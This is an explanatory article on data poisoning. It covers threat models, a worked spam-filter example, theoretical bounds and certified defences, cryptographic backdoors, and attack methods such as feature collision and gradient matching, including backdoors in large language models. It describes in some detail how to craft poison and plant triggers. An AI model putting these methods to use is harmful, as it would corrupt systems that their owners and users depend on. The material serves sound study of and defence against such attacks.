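# Data poisoning: attacks on machine learning through its training and test data

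## What data poisoning is and how attacks are described

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training or test data so that the system behaves, or seems to behave, as an attacker wants. The attacker adds, changes or removes examples. Researchers demonstrated it on spam filters as early as 2004. Image classifiers are also vulnerable, as are large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), because all three learn from material that their builders did not write and mostly cannot check.

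### How a model learns, and from what

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Training means choosing those numbers. The training data is a list of examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, the answer that the model should give. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer $f(x_i)$ falls from the label. Training searches for the function with the smallest total loss, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write as

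$$f^* = \arg\min_f \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Squared error, $(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, is a common choice of loss. If the model is a single number representing a list of numbers, the average of the list minimises squared error. A language model is trained in the same way on a huge scale. Its input is a stretch of text, the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. The training program works through the text in batches and after each one nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

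That sum contains no information about who wrote each example or why. A poison sample is a training example that an attacker planted or altered. It adds a term to the sum just as a clean example does, and the minimisation adjusts the function to fit it.

So it matters who can write training examples. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources: the public internet, data from partners, and whatever users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* adds synthetic data, which is largely the output of other models. For one recent model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anyone with a website might get their text into a web crawl. A contractor can slip in a bad example answer, a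 user can give dishonest feedback, and a model whose outputs train other models can pass on whatever it learned from its own training data. Web text dominates pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Contractors' examples and user feedback are used mostly in post-training, the later stages that turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

Nobody could read all of a large language model's training text before training begins. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 50,000 years to finish it.

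### Four things that describe an attack

Security researchers call their assumptions about an attacker a threat model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, defines its threat models by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Capability covers both what the attacker can alter and how much of it, and it helps to consider these separately.

Assumptions about what the attacker can see and change vary widely. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes an outsider who posts text on the web without knowing or controlling which pages the crawl will collect, and who never sees the training code, data or model. The outsider can, however, run the publicly released tools for filtering pretraining data and adjust the text until it passes. *PoisonForge* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only insert a small number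 of instruction-and-response pairs into a fine-tuning dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, consider both web text and fine-tuning data. They regard the web route as practical, based on earlier work, and say that researchers have studied the feasibility of infiltrating contractors much less.

An attacker may know everything about the system (a "white-box" attack) or very little ("black-box"). *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that an attacker with full access to a model's parameters can compute the poison by solving two nested problems: the inner one trains the model on the poisoned data, and the outer one adjusts the poison to do the most harm after that training. An attacker without access usually trains a stand-in model on similar data, crafts poison against it, and hopes that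 the poison also works on the real target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, since a defence that depends on a secret fails when the secret is discovered. They find it more reasonable to assume that the attacker has only partial knowledge of the data.

Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of limit on how much an attacker can change. A spammer can write any message but can get only so many into the training set. In an attack on a network monitor, each data point is a time slice already full of other people's traffic, and the attacker can change many of them, but only slightly.

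The size of an attack can be given as a poison count, the number of poison samples, or as a poison rate, their share of the training data. The same count can correspond to very different rates. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poison documents of about 1,680 tokens each made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The rate also depends on the unit counted. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes a 2008 attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The poison made up 2% of the messages, but one version of it contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail.

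Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants. Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse in general. Targeted poisoning changes its answers on chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a visual pattern or a topic. If the model classifies road signs, an untargeted attack makes it misread signs of all sorts, a targeted attack makes it misread one particular stop sign, and a backdoor makes it misread any sign with a certain sticker. To use the backdoor, the attacker also needs some control over inputs when the model is in use, such as being able to put the sticker on a sign, unless ordinary users supply the trigger themselves.

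Stealing private data is a newer aim of poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) reported no known poisoning attacks on privacy. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes one, in which the poison makes a model reveal private training records that the attacker has never seen.

Any of these attacks can be carried out with or without false labels. In clean-label poisoning, every poison sample carries a label that a human checker would accept, so checking the labels by hand does not catch the attack. For example, the attacker might imperceptibly alter a picture of a dog so that the model represents it internally much as it represents a different picture, the attacker's target.

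Researchers measure targeted and backdoor attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and their success rate was the share of outputs that switched when the trigger was present. They also tested prompts with no trigger or with a similar-looking but wrong one. These checks distinguish a working backdoor from a model that switches to German at random. Such a model would also have a high success rate, but its owners would notice the fault at once.

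### A worked example

A spam filter gives every message a score, which is higher when the wording is more spam-like. Its owner trains it on 100 legitimate messages with an average score of 0 and 100 spam messages with an average score of 10. The filter sets its threshold midway between the two averages, at 5, and blocks any message that scores higher.

An attacker now plants ten poison samples, each with a score of 30 and the label "legitimate". The legitimate average becomes

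$$\frac{100 \times 0 + 10 \times 30}{110} = 2.73$$

and the threshold moves to (2.73 + 10) / 2 = 6.36. Spam with a score of 6, which the filter used to block, passes. The poison count is 10 and the poison rate is 10 in 210, or 4.8%. If spam scores follow a bell curve around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the share of spam that gets through rises from 0.6% to 3.4%. That is a modest haul, but an average has no ceiling. Ten samples with a score of 300 would push the threshold to 18.6, and practically all spam would pass.

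If the filter used medians instead, and the legitimate scores had a standard deviation of 2, adding 10 poison samples to the 100 clean ones would move the median about five places up the list of clean scores. The median would rise from 0 to roughly 0.25, and the threshold from 5 to about 5.13. The result would be the same whether the poison samples scored 30 or 300, because the median minimises absolute error, under which every sample pulls equally hard, whereas under squared error a sample pulls harder the further away it is. Huang and colleagues protected a detector of abnormal network traffic in the same way, by replacing a measure based on variance with one based on medians. Medians stop giving this protection once poison samples outnumber the clean ones in their class.

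The example assumes that the attacker can get spam labelled "legitimate". Real spammers rarely can, because the recipient does the labelling, so Nelson and colleagues assumed that all attack mail enters training as spam. An attacker can still poison the filter with correctly labelled messages, which is called clean-label poisoning. If the attacker sends ten messages full of innocent words, each scoring −20, and the owner labels them spam, the spam average falls to 7.27, the threshold drops to 3.64, and the filter blocks a legitimate message with a score of 4.

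A filter might also reject training samples that look out of place. Barreno and colleagues analysed a detector that accepts only points within a fixed radius of the current average, then retrains on everything it has accepted. An attacker can still shift the average by repeatedly placing points just inside the edge. If the detector starts with $N$ clean points, shifting the average by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^D - 1)$ poison samples. With 100 clean points, that is 172 samples for one radius and 639 for two. The number grows exponentially because the detector keeps all its old data, which also makes it slow to adapt to legitimate changes in what is normal.

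### What data poisoning is not

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has altered to deceive a model at test time. In the toy filter, a spammer creates one by rewording a message until it scores 4. The threshold stays at 5, so other spam is no more likely to get through.

Prompt injection also happens at the time of use. The attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read while working, such as an e-mail or a web page. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists it separately from training-data poisoning and backdoors. The attack does not change the model's parameters, and its effect ends once the text is no longer in the model's input.

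Terminology gets muddier with systems that look up documents before they answer. People often speak of "poisoning" the document collection, but the remedy is different: deleting a false document stops it from influencing later answers, whereas deleting a poison sample after training cures nothing until someone retrains or repairs the model. One web page can do both jobs, if a chatbot looks it up today and a crawler collects it for the next model. (Research agents, AI systems that find and analyse data with little human help, can pick up corrupted datasets by the same look-up route.)

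An attacker with enough access can tamper with a model's weights, its learned parameters, instead of its data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* calls this model poisoning and says the access it requires may be unrealistic outside federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server. Outsourced training is a borderline case. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* counts a dishonest contractor who returns a backdoored model as a poisoning attacker, even though the customer never learns what data the contractor used. Classifications also vary. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* puts data poisoning and jailbreaks, which use prompts to bypass a model's safety rules, under one broad heading but in separate families, and official bodies have their own taxonomies.

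Honest labelling errors differ from poison only in intent, which does not affect the loss. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, noticed many legitimate messages in a public archive of spam, with no sign that an attacker had put them there. But an attacker can do more damage with the same number of messages by choosing them, whereas errors land more or less anywhere. If a user mistakenly marked ten ordinary spam messages as legitimate, with an average score of 10, the toy threshold would move from 5 to 5.45, a third as far as the attacker's ten messages moved it.

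### The spam-filter attacks of 2004 and after

Histories of poisoning often begin with John Graham-Cumming, author of the spam filter POPFile, who spoke at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with random extra words, and used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter that found the best words to add. The attack did not alter the victim's training data, and Huang and colleagues class it as evasion. The same is true of the tests Wittel and Wu published that year. When they added 100 common English words to a spam message, SpamBayes passed 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, passed none.

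The first of these attacks to use poisoning came in March 2004 from Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*. They added 102 random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to each of 481 spam messages, then trained a filter on these and 2,412 legitimate messages, so common words became evidence of spam. Precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, and from 94.5% to 84.5% in a better filter that ignored uninformative words. The filters also caught slightly more spam, so the attack hurt recipients without helping spammers. The attack also required poison in every spam message, and Stern and colleagues doubted that rival spammers would cooperate, since any who left out the added words would get more mail through.

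In 2006, Barreno and colleagues introduced the terms "causative" for attacks that influence training and "exploratory" for attacks that only probe the finished system. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues showed that a causative attack could work with a small share of the training data. About 100 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, containing 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, made the spam filter SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. At that error rate, a user switches the filter off and sees all the spam. They also tested a targeted attack, such as a dishonest contractor might use to keep a rival's bid from being seen. The attacker guessed 30% of the words in the expected message and put them in 300 spam e-mails sent to a 5,000-message inbox. The filter then classified 60% of the target messages differently, though there were only 20 targets.

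## Proofs about learning from corrupted data

Medians protect the toy spam filter against a few extreme poison samples, but not against an unlimited number. Above a certain share of poison, no learning algorithm can succeed. Theorists have roughly worked out this limit, which depends on whether the attacker wants to cause errors in general or an error on one chosen input.

### The malicious-noise bound

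In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning, now called "probably approximately correct" learning. A learning algorithm receives examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution and labelled by an unknown rule from a known class. It succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose error on fresh examples is below a chosen level ε. A year later Valiant added malicious noise to the model. An adversary gains control of each training example with a fixed probability β and can replace it with anything. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the current state of the algorithm.

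Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches

$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

A simplified version of the proof needs only two rules, A and B, that disagree on a single message, which makes up a share ε of all mail. Rule A classifies the message as spam and rule B classifies it as legitimate. If A is true, the adversary replaces every corrupted example with a copy of the message labelled "legitimate". If B is true, it labels the copies "spam". In both cases, a share (1 − β)ε of the training examples shows the message with its true label and a share β shows it with the false one. When β = (1 − β)ε, which rearranges to the formula above, the training data look the same whichever rule is true. Any label the algorithm gives the message is therefore wrong under one of the two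 rules, with an error of ε. At higher noise rates, the adversary can leave the surplus examples unchanged.

For ε = 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or 4.76%. A training set of 2,100 messages would contain 2,000 clean messages, including 100 copies of the disputed one, and 100 poison copies of that message with the opposite label. Collecting 21 million messages would not help, because the poison would grow in proportion.

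The bound is close to the best possible. Kearns and Li also showed that an algorithm that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples gets its error below ε whenever β is below ε/4 (1.25% in this example), given enough data and unlimited computing time. Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate. If a careless labeller flips labels at random, algorithms can learn many classes of rule as long as fewer than 50% of labels are flipped on average, because each message's correct label is still the more likely one. Algorithms trained on only positive or only negative examples are more fragile. If the rule is a checklist drawn from n yes-or-no features, an algorithm that sees only positive examples tolerates a malicious noise rate of less than ε/(n − 1), which is 0.05% for ε = 5% and 101 features.

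Valiant's adversary can corrupt only examples selected by chance. Theorists call the noise "nasty" if the adversary sees the whole training set and picks which examples to corrupt, as an insider with access to the finished dataset might. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) show how to convert any efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise on every possible distribution into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with barely more error. If the algorithm only has to work on one known distribution, nasty noise can be harder by any factor, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

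### Attacks on a single input

In these models the adversary wants to raise the overall error rate. An adversary who wants to cause an error on one particular input can use all the poisoned data for that purpose, which theorists call instance-targeted poisoning.

Suppose a driving system must learn, for each of 100 kinds of road sign, whether to stop. It has 50,000 training photographs, 500 of each kind, and nothing it learns about one kind helps with another. An attacker who adds slightly more than 500 mislabelled photographs of one kind, about 1% of the data, can outnumber the clean ones and make the system learn the wrong answer for that kind. If the attack is untargeted, this raises the error rate by about one percentage point. But an attacker who knows which sign a particular car will meet can poison that kind. Theorists measure the error under targeted poisoning as the share of inputs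 that the attacker could make the system get wrong, choosing the poisoned data separately for each input. Here that error is 100%, because the attacker could target any kind of sign.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that a learnable class of rules stays learnable under this kind of attack if the number of poison samples grows more slowly than the training set. If poison samples make up a fixed share of the data, the attacker can push the expected error up to 100% for some classes.

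Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) then found, in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, that if the attacker can replace a share η of the training data, the smallest error any algorithm can guarantee is proportional to ηd, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For the road signs it is 100. Against an untargeted attacker, the achievable error is proportional to η alone, so targeting can multiply the error by roughly d.

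The constants of proportionality are unknown, and Hanneke and colleagues report a large gap between their upper and lower bounds. Their formula also assumes that at least one rule in the class correctly labels all clean data. They showed that without this assumption, a deterministic algorithm can have about twice the error of the best rule, even if the poison share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The formula guarantees little for a large neural network, because the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters and ηd exceeds 100% at a tiny poison share.

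### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The VC dimension describes a whole class of rules, but some inputs are easier to learn than others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a separate limit for each input. It conjectures that if even the most data-efficient algorithm needs n clean samples to have a good chance of labelling an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poison samples in a training set of size N.

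With N = 50,000 and n = 100, that is on the order of 500 samples, or 1%. The road signs fit the rule because 100 random photographs have a 63% chance of including a given kind of sign, and 500 poison samples are enough to match the clean photographs of that kind. The rule makes intuitive sense because, at this dose, a random draw of n samples contains one poison sample on average. The estimate leaves out an unknown constant factor, so the true figure for a task might be 100 or 2,000.

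Wang and colleagues analysed three simplified problems and found the same scaling in each. In the first, the algorithm has to match k clusters of inputs to k labels. In the second, it has to memorise the labels of unrelated inputs, as with the road signs. In the third, each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. They also proved two general theorems about two data distributions that differ by δ, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Telling the distributions apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean samples, and an attacker who alters a share δ of the data can make one look exactly like the other. The claim that the scaling holds for every classification task remains a conjecture.

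The conjecture, as stated, looks too strong for inputs with noisy labels. Suppose that all 50,000 samples show the same sign and that 51% of them carry the correct label. An algorithm needs nearly 7,000 clean samples to identify the majority label with 95% confidence, so the conjecture would put the lethal dose at around seven. But the correct label leads by about 1,000 samples, so a simple majority vote would still be right after several hundred poison samples were added. The discrepancy grows as the labels approach 50:50, so no constant factor can account for it. The proof for bell-shaped clouds does not rule this out, because it gives only a minimum for n, the number of clean samples needed. The conjecture is more plausible for inputs whose correct label is hardly in doubt.

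It is also a ceiling on the best possible defence, and ordinary training may fall far below it. Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poison samples is enough for an attack would suggest this.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

One defence comes with a guarantee for each prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample, a number that depends only on the sample itself, and use it to assign the sample to one of k parts. (For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.)
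2. Train a separate model on each part, with the samples in a fixed order and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Run all k models on each new input and return the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, return whichever label comes first in a fixed list.

Adding or removing one training sample changes one part, so it changes at most one model and one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poison sample gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. The attacker does the most damage by moving that model's vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction's certificate, the number of poison samples it is guaranteed to withstand, is therefore half the gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

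Suppose 250 models vote, with 150 for "stop", 60 for "yield" and 40 for other labels, so the gap is 90. If 45 poison samples each land in a different part, they can switch 45 votes from "stop" to "yield" and tie the vote at 105 each. If "stop" wins ties, the prediction stands and the certificate is 45. If "yield" wins ties, the certificate is 44. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered sample may land in a different part. The prediction is therefore safe against 22 alterations in either case.

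The guarantee comes with lower accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The median certificate in the table is the number of added or removed samples at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified. The training times are totals for a single graphics processor.

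| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy | Median certificate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | none | 5.0 hours |

A model can learn something about digits from 20 examples but little about cats and trucks from 200 photographs, so splitting CIFAR-10 more finely lowered both the median certificate and the accuracy. Training is less of a burden than it looks because the models can train in parallel, but every prediction requires running all of them.

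The loss of accuracy nearly disappears if only the labels might be corrupted. Each model can then learn general visual features from all the images, without labels, and use only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10, with a median certificate of 392 flipped labels.

Gao et al. and Hanneke et al. used the same idea of partitioning and voting to prove that learning under targeted attack is possible. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is right, no defense can beat this approach by more than a constant factor. For example, with n = 100, 50,000 samples would be enough to train 500 models on 100 samples each. If 450 of them voted for the right label and 50 for a single rival, the certificate would be about 200, not far below the conjectured limit on the order of 500. Improving the certificate would then depend on learning more from less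 data. Wang et al. did this by distorting the training images in more varied ways, which roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on a set of German traffic signs, with similar accuracy.

### Certificates of correctness

A certificate of this kind guarantees that poison did not change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. A filter that calls every message legitimate, whatever its training data, would be certified against any amount of poison. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) showed how to certify that a prediction is correct.

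Suppose that some cut-off score perfectly separates clean spam from clean legitimate mail, and that at most ten training messages are poisoned. The true cut-off then misclassifies at most ten training messages, so the algorithm considers every cut-off with at most ten errors. If these range from 4 to 6, a message with a score of 7 must be spam, and the algorithm certifies it as spam. A message with a score of 5 would be spam under some of the cut-offs and legitimate under others, so the algorithm abstains. Balcan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can certify more inputs than this one. An attacker who stays within the budget can force it to abstain more often but cannot make it certify a wrong answer.

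The guarantee depends on knowing a class of rules that contains the true one, and it weakens as the class gets bigger. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that the algorithm must abstain whenever two rules in the class fit all the training data but disagree on the input. Large neural networks are flexible enough for this to happen on almost any new input. The general method also has to retrain the classifier for each input. Blum and Saless propose certificates that hold if the true rule is simpler than a stated level of complexity, so the user has to judge how complex the true rule could be. They also give faster algorithms for some special cases.

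### Undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who controls the training itself, rather than only the data. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it.

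One way to build such a backdoor uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a signature checker to the model, which treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. The checker overrides the model's output if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If one-way functions exist, nobody without the secret key can find, in any reasonable time, an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some of the doctored applications does not help anyone forge another. The method works for any classifier, but an auditor who inspected the model's internals might notice the checker.

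A more elaborate backdoor passes even that inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to any input flips the sign of every first-layer feature, which reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern would be as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, a problem that some cryptography relies on being hard. A variant for another type of network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster of connections in a random graph. Both proofs assume that these problems are hard, and a fast algorithm for either would invalidate the corresponding proof. If the assumptions hold, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained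 one, even given all its parameters and training data. Even if the company proved that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, the bank would still have to check where the random numbers came from.

An outsider who supplies only data cannot choose those random numbers or add a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because poison samples tend to leave statistical traces in the trained model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more general reason why such an attacker has less power. Suppose the model gets information about the trigger rule only from the labels of the training examples, which mark whether each input contains the trigger. If training installs the backdoor successfully, the training program has learned the rule from those labels. A defender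 with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a single secret position was in the upper half of the range. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised much of their training data, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance on new lists.

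The proof does not cover poison inputs that the attacker has crafted around a secret key. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone who only suspects a backdoor would not have. It therefore does not show that poisoned models are easy to detect.

### From proofs to real systems

The limits on learning hold for any algorithm, but they describe the worst case. Kearns and Li assume an adversary who knows the true rule and a data distribution that suits the attack. A spammer who has to guess what is in someone's inbox will probably do less damage with the same number of messages.

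The guarantees hold for any attacker, but only up to a limit on the amount of corrupted data, which somebody has to estimate. A certificate of 45 covers up to 45 corrupted samples, so one person with 50 web pages could exceed it. Deep Partition Aggregation is also hard to apply to large language models. Splitting the pretraining text 250 ways would produce 250 much weaker models, and their answers would be hard to count as votes because two models rarely write the same sentence.

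Even where a certificate applies, it gives only a lower limit on the number of poison samples an attack needs. If half of the photographs in a test set are certified as safe against nine poison samples, changing some of those predictions might take ten, or it might take a thousand. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because one that works with 50 poison samples shows that 50 are enough.

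## Experiments on image and text classifiers

After the spam-filter attacks, researchers turned to more general classifiers, mostly for images. In about ten years they went from flipping labels in small datasets to planting backdoors in models trained on millions of pictures from the web. An attack's success rate depends heavily on how the victim trains the model, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the experimental set-up.

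### Label flipping

The simplest way to poison a classifier is to change the labels of some training examples without changing the examples. A user of a shared spam filter could do this by marking messages incorrectly. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this leaves no strange-looking artifacts in the data, although anyone who checks the labels can see that they are wrong.

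Much of the early work attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on each side. In 2011 Biggio and colleagues tested both random and deliberately chosen flips of training labels. The chosen flips did damage even when the training method was meant to tolerate label errors.

Finding the most damaging labels to flip is hard. An attacker who flips ten of 100 training labels has about 17 trillion combinations to choose from, and testing each one would require training a new classifier. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in a journal in 2015) therefore uses approximate searches. One search alternates between training a classifier on the current labels, including the flipped ones, and looking for flips that this new classifier fits well but the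 original classifier fits badly. This produces a set of false labels that are consistent with one another and together support a wrong boundary. Xiao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and all the training data, so their attacks estimate the worst case.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

An attacker who can add examples has to choose their content as well as their labels. Suppose that $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ the poison and $V$ a separate validation set on which the attacker measures the damage. The attacker's problem is

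$$\max_{P} \sum_{(x,y)\in V} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x),\,y\big)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training on clean data and poison, and the left-hand side is the attacker's search for the poison that makes the resulting parameters $\theta^*$ perform worst. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss on one chosen input paired with the wrong label. Either way, the attacker has to know how a small change in the poison would affect the trained model, and finding out by trial and error would mean retraining for every change.

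Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a way around this. The boundary of a support vector machine depends only on the examples that lie on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of it. While a small change to the poison leaves that group of examples the same, the boundary moves smoothly, and a set of linear equations gives the rate at which it moves. The attack goes as follows:

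1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the classifier on the clean data and this poison sample.
3. Calculate which change to the poison sample would raise the validation loss fastest.
4. Make a small change in that direction, update the classifier, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0). In the runs they showed, a single poison sample raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started from a randomly chosen image with a flipped label and then optimised its pixels, which caused most of the damage. A 7 labelled "1", for example, gradually took on the straighter lower stroke of a 1. But the attacker again knew all the training data, and with so few images the results varied a lot from one sample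 to the next.

The same calculation is impractical for a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable parameters, because the attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel through all of training. MetaPoison, a method from 2020, traces the effect through only a couple of training steps, but does so for 24 models at different stages of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that MetaPoison takes as much computation as about 8,900 passes through the training data. Most attacks on deep networks replace the two-level problem with one that takes less computation.

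### Feature collision

One substitute is to make a poison image look like one thing to a person and another to the network. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start with a target image $t$, say a fish that the attacker wants the model to call a dog, and a base image $b$, an ordinary picture of a dog. The poison image is

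$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers that its last layer uses to choose a label. The first term pulls the poison's representation towards the fish's, and the second keeps the poison's pixels close to the dog's, so a human checker correctly labels the result "dog". When the last layer learns to label the poison "dog", it tends to give the fish the same label because their representations are close.

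This attack works very well when the victim takes a network someone else has trained and retrains only its last layer, a common form of transfer learning. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poison image, and it always succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. They cautioned that this success rate was unusual because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit any poison sample.

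A single poison image failed when the victim retrained all the layers. The earlier layers learned to tell the poison from the target, and the poison's representation moved back among those of other images in its class. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues laid a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, over each of 50 different base images. The attack then made the network mistake a bird for a dog about 60% of the time. When the targets were aeroplanes and the bases were frogs, it succeeded for 53% of random targets and for 70% of aeroplanes that were already hard for the model to classify. Even in these tests, the victim started from a trained network and trained it for only ten more passes through the data.

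Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's network, since another network will represent the same poison differently. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) tries to overcome this by crafting the poison against several networks at once and surrounding the target with poison samples in each network's representation. (Nightshade, a tool for artists, uses hidden changes of a similar kind against image generators.)

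### Gradient matching

Poisoning is harder when the victim trains a network from scratch, because there is no fixed representation in which to create a collision. If the attacker could insert the target image with the wrong label, the network would learn that label during training. Geiping and colleagues found a way to imitate the effect of that mislabelled image with correctly labelled ones.

For each training example, the gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the loss would change if the parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If $g_t$ is the gradient for the mislabelled target and $g_p$ is the sum of the gradients for the poison images with their correct labels, the attacker adjusts the poison images to minimise

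$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

This quantity is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Each time the victim trains on well-matched poison, its parameters move roughly as they would if the mislabelled target were in the training set. The gradients are taken over the parameters of every layer, so the poison influences the representation while the network is still learning it.

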